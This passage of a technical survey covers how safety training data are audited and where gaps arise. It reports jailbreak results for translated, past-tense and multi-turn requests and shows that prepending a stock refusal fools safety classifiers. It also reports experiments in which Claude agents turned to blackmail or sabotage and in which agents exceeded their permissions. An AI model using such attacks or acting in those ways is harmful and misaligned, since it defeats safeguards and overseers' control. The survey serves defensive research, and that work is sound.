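The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a large $d$ marks a prompt unlike anything in the safety data. The result depends heavily on the choice of vectors. Vectors that capture meaning would probably place a past-tense request close to its present-tense version, so $d$ would be small even if the safety data contained only the present-tense version.

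Activations can also be misleading when predicting safety failures. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first few characters of a response and let Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, write the rest. They compared two openings that differ only in punctuation and spacing. Both moved the model's activations closer to those from worked reasoning examples in the training data, but on unsafe XSTest prompts the model gave harmful answers 42.4% of the time with one opening and 0.2% with the other.

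A third measure, the joint count, records how often a cue occurs with each label or behaviour. Audits for over-refusal use the same count, but here the auditor looks for combinations that never occur. Wang and colleagues showed that such pairings can cause behaviour, although their experiment was about mathematics. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late part of Olmo's pretraining data. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of those data and retrained the model. When they made its responses begin with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of math problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample.

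### Languages

Early results on languages fitted the hypothesis well. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that harmful prompts could succeed against GPT-4 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, which have little text online, compared with less than 15% of the time in high-resource languages.

For many newer models, the safety gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has nearly disappeared. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail, a 2023 test, on 13 newer models in ten languages. On average, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about equally safe in both groups. But the gap was 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE 3.5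 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. It is therefore still reasonable to predict that some models will be less safe in a language like Swahili. The test cannot show why the gap closed for the others. Their developers may have added safety data in more languages, or refusals may now transfer better from English.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found much the same on a small set of 47 prompts. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had given harmful answers to 83% of Swahili prompts. Of the seven later models they tested, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of prompts in any language, with 13% in Swahili and 17% in isiZulu.

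Spreading the harmful request over a conversation worked far better. On average, these attacks succeeded 73% of the time in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. English was the easiest language to attack in, even though it presumably has the most safety data. Poor machine translation explains part of this, since the models often gave irrelevant or garbled replies in isiZulu and isiXhosa. When native speakers ran the conversations, success in those two languages rose by 12 or 13 percentage points, though the speakers tested only three of the seven models.

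The amount of text in a language also predicted attack success poorly. Afrikaans and Swahili make up the same share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. With native speakers, the attacks succeeded 89% of the time in Afrikaans and 63% in Swahili, but Marx and Dunaiski had only one Swahili speaker.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that, across ten languages, models gave more unsafe answers in the languages where their general accuracy was lower (a rank correlation of −0.70). This is another difficulty for the coverage hypothesis, under which risk should be greatest where a model is capable and its safety data are thin. Perhaps languages with little pretraining text also have almost no safety data, and a weak grasp of a language is enough to answer a harmful question. But English was among the least safe languages for Anthropic's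 Sonnet.

The main experiment by Lee and colleagues contradicted their prediction that prompts about Korean institutions and places would get past refusals that models had learned mostly from Western examples. Their 1,235 adversarial prompts exist in English and Korean, and more than half also have versions set in the United States and in South Korea. Across 14 models, harm scores on a 100-point scale were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and 4.5 points lower with a Korean setting than with an American one.

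The attacks partly explain the Korean advantage. When the researchers removed the jailbreak techniques and asked for the harmful content directly, the advantage shrank for closed models, and open models became less safe in Korean than in English. Jailbreaks written for English seem to work less well in translation, which can hide a real gap in coverage.

### Past-tense requests

Tense is a simpler test, because nearly every model handles the past tense well. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is uneven because each direct request got only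 one attempt, but a single rewrite still worked on GPT-4o for 57% of the requests.

Future-tense versions worked less often, on 61% of the requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that the safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. Counting the tenses in the safety data would help to decide between these explanations, but the developers had not released those data. The rewriting can also turn a demand to write something harmful into a question about how people used to write such things, and the answer may be less dangerous.

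They then added the missing examples by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these with varying amounts of ordinary conversation and tested on the other 50 requests.

| Past-tense refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
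| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to protect against past-tense requests that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that a developer can close such a gap. It is weaker evidence that the gap caused the failure, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same number of present-tense refusals, and the right-hand column suggests the model had partly learned to refuse more requests of every kind.

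The newest models in the study were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. The attack succeeded on 84% of the requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, though the answers were often less detailed. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

To explain why refusals transfer between languages but not between tenses, Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent a sentence and its translation similarly but represent past and present differently. If so, an auditor could estimate how well refusals transfer between two cells of a coverage table by comparing activations in the base model, before any safety training. They did not test this.

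### Refusal wording in safety classifiers

The most complete check of a joint count comes from safety classifiers, models that label prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the labels in WildGuardMix, the data behind WildGuard's judge. These are the totals for its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts:

| Response | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
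|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Compliance | 2,294 | 8,341 |

The data contain no responses that refuse and then give the harmful content anyway, so a classifier trained on these data could treat any refusal wording as proof that a response is harmless.

Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a stock refusal to the start of 282 harmful responses without otherwise changing them. At least one of three refusals changed WildGuard-7B's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the responses. Three control sentences, such as a fact about Paris, did so for 0.7%. The classifier had detected only 67% of the responses without the refusals, so adding them undid more than half of its correct detections. A bare apology changed 7% of the verdicts, compared with 38% for an apology followed by a complete refusal.

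Other classifiers mostly follow the pattern. In GR-Train, another training set, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful, and refusal wording changed 22% and 16% of the verdicts of two classifiers trained on it. For two classifiers trained on Aegis2 data, the figure was about 5%, hardly more than for the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra harmless responses that decline in many different ways. Adding them makes a stock refusal a less reliable sign of harmlessness, but it doesn't add harmful responses that contain refusals, so it is unclear why it would help so much. The classifiers also differ in other ways, including size, which affects the results. Of the two trained on GR-Train, the one with 1 billion parameters was easier to mislead than the one with 8 billion.

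Feng and colleagues report that they did the count before the test, and that the imbalance suggested their hypothesis. This makes the hypothesis stronger than an explanation found after a failure. But the classifiers had already been trained, so it was not a forecast made before training. The researchers also didn't retrain any classifier on balanced data, so the result doesn't prove that the imbalance was the cause. They reduced the average error across seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4% by switching off a small share of each model's internal components, which is a useful repair but doesn't identify the data responsible.

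Adding refusals to harmful responses led WildGuard-7B to label 51.5% of them as refusals. This weakness also affects jailbreak research, because an assistant that apologizes and then complies could look safer than it is in any test that relies on this judge, including Tülu 3's.

### Refusals that reach beyond the data

Refusals extend beyond the combinations of prompt form, language and topic that appear in the safety data; otherwise, models would be far easier to jailbreak. They can spread to new kinds of harm, just as they spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Tülu 3 kept many of its refusals even when trained without its safety datasets. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a classifier trained only on cyber harm, with a prompt about only cyber harm, learned to flag harm in general.

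Experiments with agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, give mixed results. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes training an agent not to exceed its permissions even when doing so would be to its advantage. On 24 new tasks, the agent exceeded them less often, even when the researchers reworded the permission or set a separate limit for each account. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), however, models learned to imitate a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well than the unsafe behaviour. In a coverage table, both cases would appear as the same kind of gap, a new task with no training examples.

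Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models, working as agents, sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. These are not jailbreaks, because no user asks for the harmful act, but they raise the same question of whether safety training carries over to prompt forms missing from its data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. In one experiment, they left the harmful user requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas then fell faster during training. Because the topics of the requests stayed the same, this result supports the view that the gap in coverage contributed to the misbehaviour.

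Their attempts to fill the gap directly are harder to reconcile with it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved:

| Added training data | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
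| The same approach with more data (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The similar dilemmas are much closer to the test than the advice data is by any measure of coverage, because in the advice data the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, with no tools. Yet 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. The content of the responses mattered more than how close the prompts were to the test. Improving the responses to the similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

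Training on similar dilemmas also improved little beyond the test and did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of those audits. A developer who fills an empty cell with near copies of a test may therefore raise the model's score without making it safer. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems such as one specific jailbreak. The past-tense experiment is an example of such training.

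Even an auditor who has read all the alignment data may be unable to predict the outcome. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different sets of documents about how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values depending on which set they had been trained on.

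## Preference pairs: what chosen and rejected responses teach

Counts of words, topics and refusals are less useful for preference pairs than for SFT data, because in DPO the model learns from the difference between the two responses. A refusal makes refusing more likely if it is the chosen response and less likely if it is the rejected one. If both responses are refusals, the pair has little effect on how often the model refuses.

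### How a dataset full of refusals can teach compliance

Suppose a preference dataset has 1,000 pairs with harmful prompts:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusal | 600 |
| Refusal | Compliance | 100 |
| Compliance | Refusal | 250 |
| Compliance | Compliance | 50 |

Only 350 of the 1,000 pairs compare a refusal with a compliant answer, and the compliant answer is the chosen response in 250 of them. Refusals still make up 1,550 of the 2,000 responses and 700 of the 1,000 chosen ones, so an auditor who looked only at either of these totals would expect DPO to make the model more cautious.

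The DPO formula shows what happens next. As a simplification, suppose training can change only the model's general tendency to refuse. Let $w$ be the value of $g$ for a refusal minus its value for a compliant answer, so a positive $w$ means that training has made refusals more likely. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers then have no effect, because $g(\text{chosen}) - g(\text{rejected})$ is zero whatever the value of $w$. For the other 350 pairs, DPO maximizes

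$$100 \log \sigma(\beta w) + 250 \log \sigma(-\beta w)$$

The maximum is at $\beta w = \log(100/250) \approx -0.92$. Since $w$ is negative, the model refuses less often than it did before DPO. Adding 10,000 pairs in which both responses are refusals would not change that.

A real model can also learn different lessons for different prompts. If the 100 pairs that favour refusal are about weapons and the 250 that favour compliance are about fraud, the model may become stricter about weapons and laxer about fraud. An audit therefore has to compare the two responses in each pair separately for each kind of prompt.

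Preference pairs that favor a harmful answer over a refusal can arise unintentionally. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness when it scored responses for Tülu 3, so a detailed answer to a harmful prompt could easily score higher than a refusal.

### Describing text with features

An auditor could look for differences in refusal alone, but would then miss any difference that nobody had thought of. Several research groups instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features. At each token, the model computes a list of numbers $x$. The SAE converts $x$ into a much longer list $a$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

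$$a = f(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2\, a + b_2$$

Training adjusts the $W$s and $b$s so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while nearly all the entries of $a$ are zero. Each entry is a feature. Because so few features are active at once, many match something recognizable, such as mentions of dogs. Another language model reads passages that do and don't activate a feature and writes a label for it.

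The model that reads the text can be different from the one that wrote it and the one that will train on it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, to analyse many datasets. They recorded each feature's strongest activation in each document, then compared how often features occurred in different datasets. Directly asking a language model to find the differences cost two to eight times as much and turned up smaller differences on average.

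They also looked for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly. Their measure is normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both features. The fraction inside the upper logarithm is the lift from the audits for over-refusal, and the division makes the maximum 1. The researchers discarded pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". In one check, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, but a language model found them only in some orderings of the texts. (Rare coincidences are still a problem, because two features that each occur only once, in the same document, score 1.)

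Jiang and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, and it linked mathematics, lists and LaTeX formatting in the prompt to "hope" in the response. The linked examples were math solutions that ended with "I hope it is correct". The team then tested Tülu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. Problems with several parts and a named character tended to trigger it, even in some coding questions. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. Jiang and colleagues found the pattern in the data before they saw the habit in the model, although the model already existed and the habit is harmless. Murray and colleagues instead started from Tülu 3's failures and searched back through the data.

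This SAE has 65,536 features, but only 61,521 have descriptions, possibly because its developer, the interpretability company Goodfire, removed many features related to harm. A safety auditor using the public version could miss some of the concepts most important to the audit.

### Votes for and against refusals

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarizes preference data as a short list of written principles that a language model can apply to new pairs. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose, and distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. If both responses in every pair refuse, or neither does, the labels contain no information about whether people want refusals.

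The method first turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning. It subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, then trains a small sparse autoencoder on the differences from all the pairs. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model labels the features, and a statistical model then estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

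With so few features, the method predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672. A reward model, which is a language model trained to predict these choices without explaining them, reached 0.766. The features captured about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. These figures apply only to more subjective conversations, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

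Several of the features concern refusing or avoiding a request:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 points |
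| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |

HH-RLHF is an early set of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, penalized refusal more heavily than any other feature of a response. Developers often mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may contain contradictory signals.

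The signals may contradict each other less than they appear to in the table. The method compares responses without the prompt, so the 31-point penalty covers refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A vote against a needless refusal gives developers useful information about over-refusal. But LMArena users also often voted for toxic content over a refusal. Relabelling the harmful examples raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% with no loss in overall performance. RewardBench 2 tests reward models, so this result does not show how much safer an assistant trained on the corrected votes would be.

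### The Dolci audit, step by step

The most complete audit of a preference dataset so far covers Dolci, the open post-training data for the Olmo 3 models. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data and used SAE features to look for what its 259,842 usable preference pairs would teach that model. Their dataset-wide method has six steps:

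1. Pass both responses in every pair through the SFT model. For pair $i$ and feature $g$, record the share of tokens on which the feature is active, $c_{i,g}$ in the chosen response and $r_{i,g}$ in the rejected one.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts, because an SAE often splits one concept into many narrow features. This gives 814 feature clusters.
3. Group the preference pairs by what their responses are about. To do this, add up each cluster's activity in both responses, $c_{i,g} + r_{i,g}$, and put pairs with similar totals together. This gives 512 data clusters, with a median of 401 pairs each.
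4. Score the difference between the two responses. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response only, −1 if the same is true of the rejected response only, and 0 otherwise. The average over feature cluster $m$ is the score $u_{i,m}$.
5. Compare the average score inside each data cluster $B_k$ with the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k}(u_{i,m})$$

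6. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and keep only results with the same sign in both.

Suppose a feature cluster for refusals has ten features. In one pair about graphic violence, six of them are active only in the rejected response and one only in the chosen response. The pair's score is $(1-6)/10 = -0.5$. If the average score is −0.30 among pairs about graphic violence and +0.02 among other pairs, $\Delta$ is −0.32. The auditor would predict that DPO makes the model less likely to refuse requests for graphic violence.

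The third step groups pairs without considering which response was chosen, so two pairs about graphic violence fall in the same data cluster even if a refusal was chosen in one and rejected in the other. If pairs were grouped by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses instead, the fifth step would mostly find the same differences used to form the groups.

Comparing preference pairs inside a topic with those outside it removes dataset-wide differences, such as those caused by chosen responses being longer. It would also hide a preference against refusals that was equally strong for every topic, so an auditor should check the overall average too.

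A second version of the audit groups features of the prompts. For each group, it takes the pairs whose prompts show those features most strongly and tests whether their chosen and rejected responses differ in an unusual way. This version is better suited to detecting over-refusal because it can distinguish datasets that reward refusing unsafe requests from those that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice.

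The dataset-wide audit found that Dolci contains many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. The prompt-specific audit found odder patterns, including a group of prompts in which users asked for crude comic fan fiction about flatulence. In the published examples, the chosen response was the story and the rejected one was a stock refusal.

### How well the audit predicted the trained model

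Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's preference pairs and compared its responses with those of the SFT model. For the dataset-wide audit, predicted and observed feature changes had an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. For the prompt-specific audit, $R^2$ was 0.58. They suggest the fit was weaker because many of this audit's prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

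An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was easy. It covered one dataset and one model, the test prompts came from that dataset, and the predictions and measurements used the same SAE features. If an SAE has no feature for some kind of harm, neither the prediction nor the measurement can include it. The score also covers every kind of change, including formatting and tone, so it doesn't show how accurately the audit predicts safety failures.

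Standard safety tests provide a more independent check. For Llama 3.1 8B, average safety fell from 0.849 after SFT to 0.758 after DPO, and the share of harmful answers rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The direction matches the audit's prediction, though the audit had not predicted the size of the change. The researchers also measured three other models, and retrained all four without some of the pairs that rewarded compliance over refusal:

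| Model | Harmful answers after SFT | After DPO | After DPO without 5% of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

The first three models were trained on Dolci's preference pairs and the last on Tülu 3's. DPO also made all four more willing to answer harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak-style requests. They answered 88–90% of these prompts before DPO and 98–100% after it. Models trained without the removed pairs still answered 93–98%. The same preference data can therefore reduce over-refusal and weaken resistance to harmful requests.

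The retraining is good evidence that pairs rewarding compliance caused much of the harm. It is weaker evidence for the value of the SAE audit, because the researchers used a simpler method to choose which pairs to remove. They took the difference between the SFT model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts as a direction for refusal, then removed the pairs in which the rejected response scored furthest above the chosen one along this direction. An auditor who already suspects a problem with refusals may need only this method, or even just a classifier that marks which responses refuse.

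Someone could also have predicted the fall in safety without opening the dataset, by assuming that DPO on a general-purpose mixture always reduces it. The 8B Tülu 3 model had lost six points of average safety at the same stage in 2024, and all four models here lost some. Unlike that assumption, the audit points to the kinds of pairs responsible. It needs only the data and the SFT model, so a developer could run it before DPO, although Bhalla and colleagues do not report settling on their predictions before they trained the model.

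A developer would also have to decide which findings to take seriously. The 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters form more than 400,000 combinations. The check on two halves of the data removes many chance results, but it does not rank the remaining ones by how dangerous they are.

### When the audit finds a pattern but not its cause

Bhalla and colleagues used the prompt-specific audit to make four narrower predictions, and all four behaviours became more common after DPO. When a prompt described a benchmark without naming it, the model named it correctly 25% of the time, up from 8%. In responses to 100 requests for resources about sensitive topics, the number of non-working links rose from 37 to 412. The model also praised users' physics questions more and wrote more of the questionable fan fiction.

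Removing the suspicious pairs barely helped. After the researchers dropped the whole group of benchmark prompts, the model named the benchmark 28% of the time, slightly more than before. It still produced 354 broken links after they dropped 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link. Filtering the fan-fiction pairs left the content score almost unchanged.

The researchers found a much larger group of similar fan-fiction examples in the SFT data. They suggest that DPO strengthened a habit the model already had, and that preference pairs can do this even if none of them is about fan fiction. In another experiment, they tried to plant habits by rewriting about 5% of the preference pairs so that the chosen response had some trait, such as working the word "goblin" into explanations. They also had to add the trait to about 5% of the SFT responses, because it was otherwise too rare for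 DPO to strengthen without training settings that damaged the model's other abilities. The same preference pairs can therefore affect two models differently, which an audit of the pairs alone will miss.

### Harmful requests with formatting instructions

OLMo 2 7B, an earlier open model, has a more specific safety failure. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) asked it for "a message spreading false information about a competitor". The model refused every time, both after SFT and after DPO. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT model still always refused, but the DPO model complied 95% of the time. Compliance also rose sharply after DPO across 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rise was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

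To find the preference pairs responsible, they built a probe, a direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour. Another model wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model complied, and only when the instruction was present. Let $h(y)$ be the SFT model's average activations while it reads response $y$. The probe is the average difference between the two models' responses:

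$$v = \operatorname{mean}\big[h(y_{\text{DPO}}) - h(y_{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

Each preference pair then gets a score for how closely its own difference points in the same direction:

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(v,\; h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The method extends persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. As a check, the researchers added $v$ to the SFT model's activations while it was answering. The model then complied with many more harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, but with hardly any more when they didn't.

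The five highest-scoring training pairs are mostly requests for crude or sexual comic fiction, along with a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In each, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. None of them resembles a request to spread false information about a competitor, so a search by topic would probably not have connected them to the failure. The high-scoring prompts do often have detailed instructions about tone and format. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, refusals were chosen over compliant answers, so the dataset pushed the model in both directions.

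The researchers first noticed this failure in conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, rather than predicting it from the training data. Their probe requires responses from the DPO model, so it can be built only after training. A developer could try to write the harmful responses by hand and build a similar probe before training, but would first have to suspect that formatting instructions were a weak point.

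Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find new behaviours without choosing one in advance. They compared the differences between the two models' responses to random prompts with the differences within random training pairs, and grouped the results. One group showed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests. They do not claim that this method would have found the specific effect of formatting instructions. The method also requires the finished model.

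### Removing or reversing the responsible pairs

To test the ranking, the researchers changed the dataset of about 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the same SFT model:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

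The reductions are relative to a model retrained on the full dataset. Swapping the labels slightly reduced performance on grade-school math, and both filtering and swapping slightly increased over-refusal. Swapping worked better than filtering, which fits the researchers' view that many of these labels were wrong. Twenty models had written the responses, and GPT-4o's grades determined which one was chosen, as with Tülu 3.

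The 84% figure is not directly comparable with the other two. If all 20 models had contributed equally, dropping every pair that involved any of four models would remove about 37% of the data, whereas the 30,000 pairs make up only 8%. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four, so the result does not identify four models as clearly to blame.

When each method removed 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced harmful responses more than either a language-model judge, which scored how toxic each response was, or a gradient-based method, which estimates how training on each pair would change the model. Both alternatives did better than the probe at the smallest number of removed pairs tested, so someone who can delete only a few thousand pairs might prefer the judge.

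Scoring the full dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. For that, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of the 8,000 requests from each model, with and without a formatting instruction. A judge scored all 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as were scored to rank the whole training set. The probe is therefore cheap mainly for a developer who already has examples of the failure.

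Success in this case may not carry over to other behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested judges, probes and gradient-based methods for choosing which data to remove from the training of OLMo models. For most behaviours, no method worked better than removing data at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", but the model told users "Your feelings are valid" just as often after the removal of the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest. The methods did work when the researchers planted harmful data in a harmless dataset, and the judge did best, followed by the probe. Training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, could also reproduce most of the models' general assistant-like habits. If many parts of a dataset can each teach the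 same habit, removing the most obvious examples will leave plenty of others.

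## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Suppose a model helps with a harmful request, and its developer wants to know which training examples are responsible. The most direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. Doing this for every example in Tülu 3's SFT data would take 939,344 retrainings. Training data attribution estimates the result instead. Many of its methods derive from the influence function, a formula from 1970s statistics that estimates how a model would change if one example counted slightly more or less.

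### The influence function

Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how poorly the model reproduces example $z$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

At the minimum, the gradient (slope) of this expression is zero. The extra term adds $\varepsilon \nabla L(z,\theta)$ to the gradient, so the parameters must move by some amount $\Delta\theta$ that cancels it. The size of the move depends on the curvature $H$, which records how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. For a small $\varepsilon$, the two effects cancel when $H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$, so

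$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Let $f(\theta)$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model refuses a certain prompt. Multiplying the move by the gradient of $f$ gives the change in behaviour, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $z$:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The last factor is the direction the example pushes the parameters, up to its sign. The inverse curvature converts that push into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the average loss is flat. The first factor converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. A positive score means more weight on $z$ should strengthen the behaviour. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

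A small example shows the formula at work. Fit the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a single number $\theta$, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. To estimate what happens to $\theta$ without the 10:

1. The behaviour is $\theta$ itself, so its gradient is 1.
2. The curvature of the average loss is 1, and so is its inverse.
3. The gradient of the loss for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$.

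The influence is $-(1 \times 1 \times -6) = 6$. Removing the number changes its weight by $-1/4$, so the estimated change in the mean is $-1.5$ and the estimated new mean is 2.5. The true mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

The estimate falls short because the formula holds the curvature fixed, although removing one of four numbers also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing $-1.5$ by the remaining 0.75 gives the exact change of $-2$. For a mean, this error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate captures 99.9% of the effect of removing one number and 90% of the effect of removing 100 together.

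### Why the gap can grow in a large network

Unlike a mean, a language model has no single best set of parameter values, and the curvature of its loss varies from place to place. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the gradient is not zero and the derivation no longer strictly holds. The curvature can also be zero or negative in some directions, and then the inverse either doesn't exist or gives a change in the wrong direction. Researchers therefore use a version of the curvature that is never negative and add a small constant to it, which is called damping. Damping keeps the calculation stable, but it also reduces the estimated movement in flat directions, where parameters move most easily.

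A network retrained without the example may also end up with quite different parameters, because of its starting weights or the details of the optimization, but the formula only describes small changes to the original parameters.

The error may be worst when examples overlap. Suppose any one of 50 training examples is enough to teach a model to refuse questions about lock picking. Removing any one changes nothing, so each has an influence score close to zero. The 50 scores add up to almost nothing, yet removing all 50 examples would eliminate the refusals. Alignment data contain many near-duplicates of this kind.

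### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. An older method, LiSSA, avoids storing $H$ by approximating the answer iteratively, but it can need thousands of iterations.

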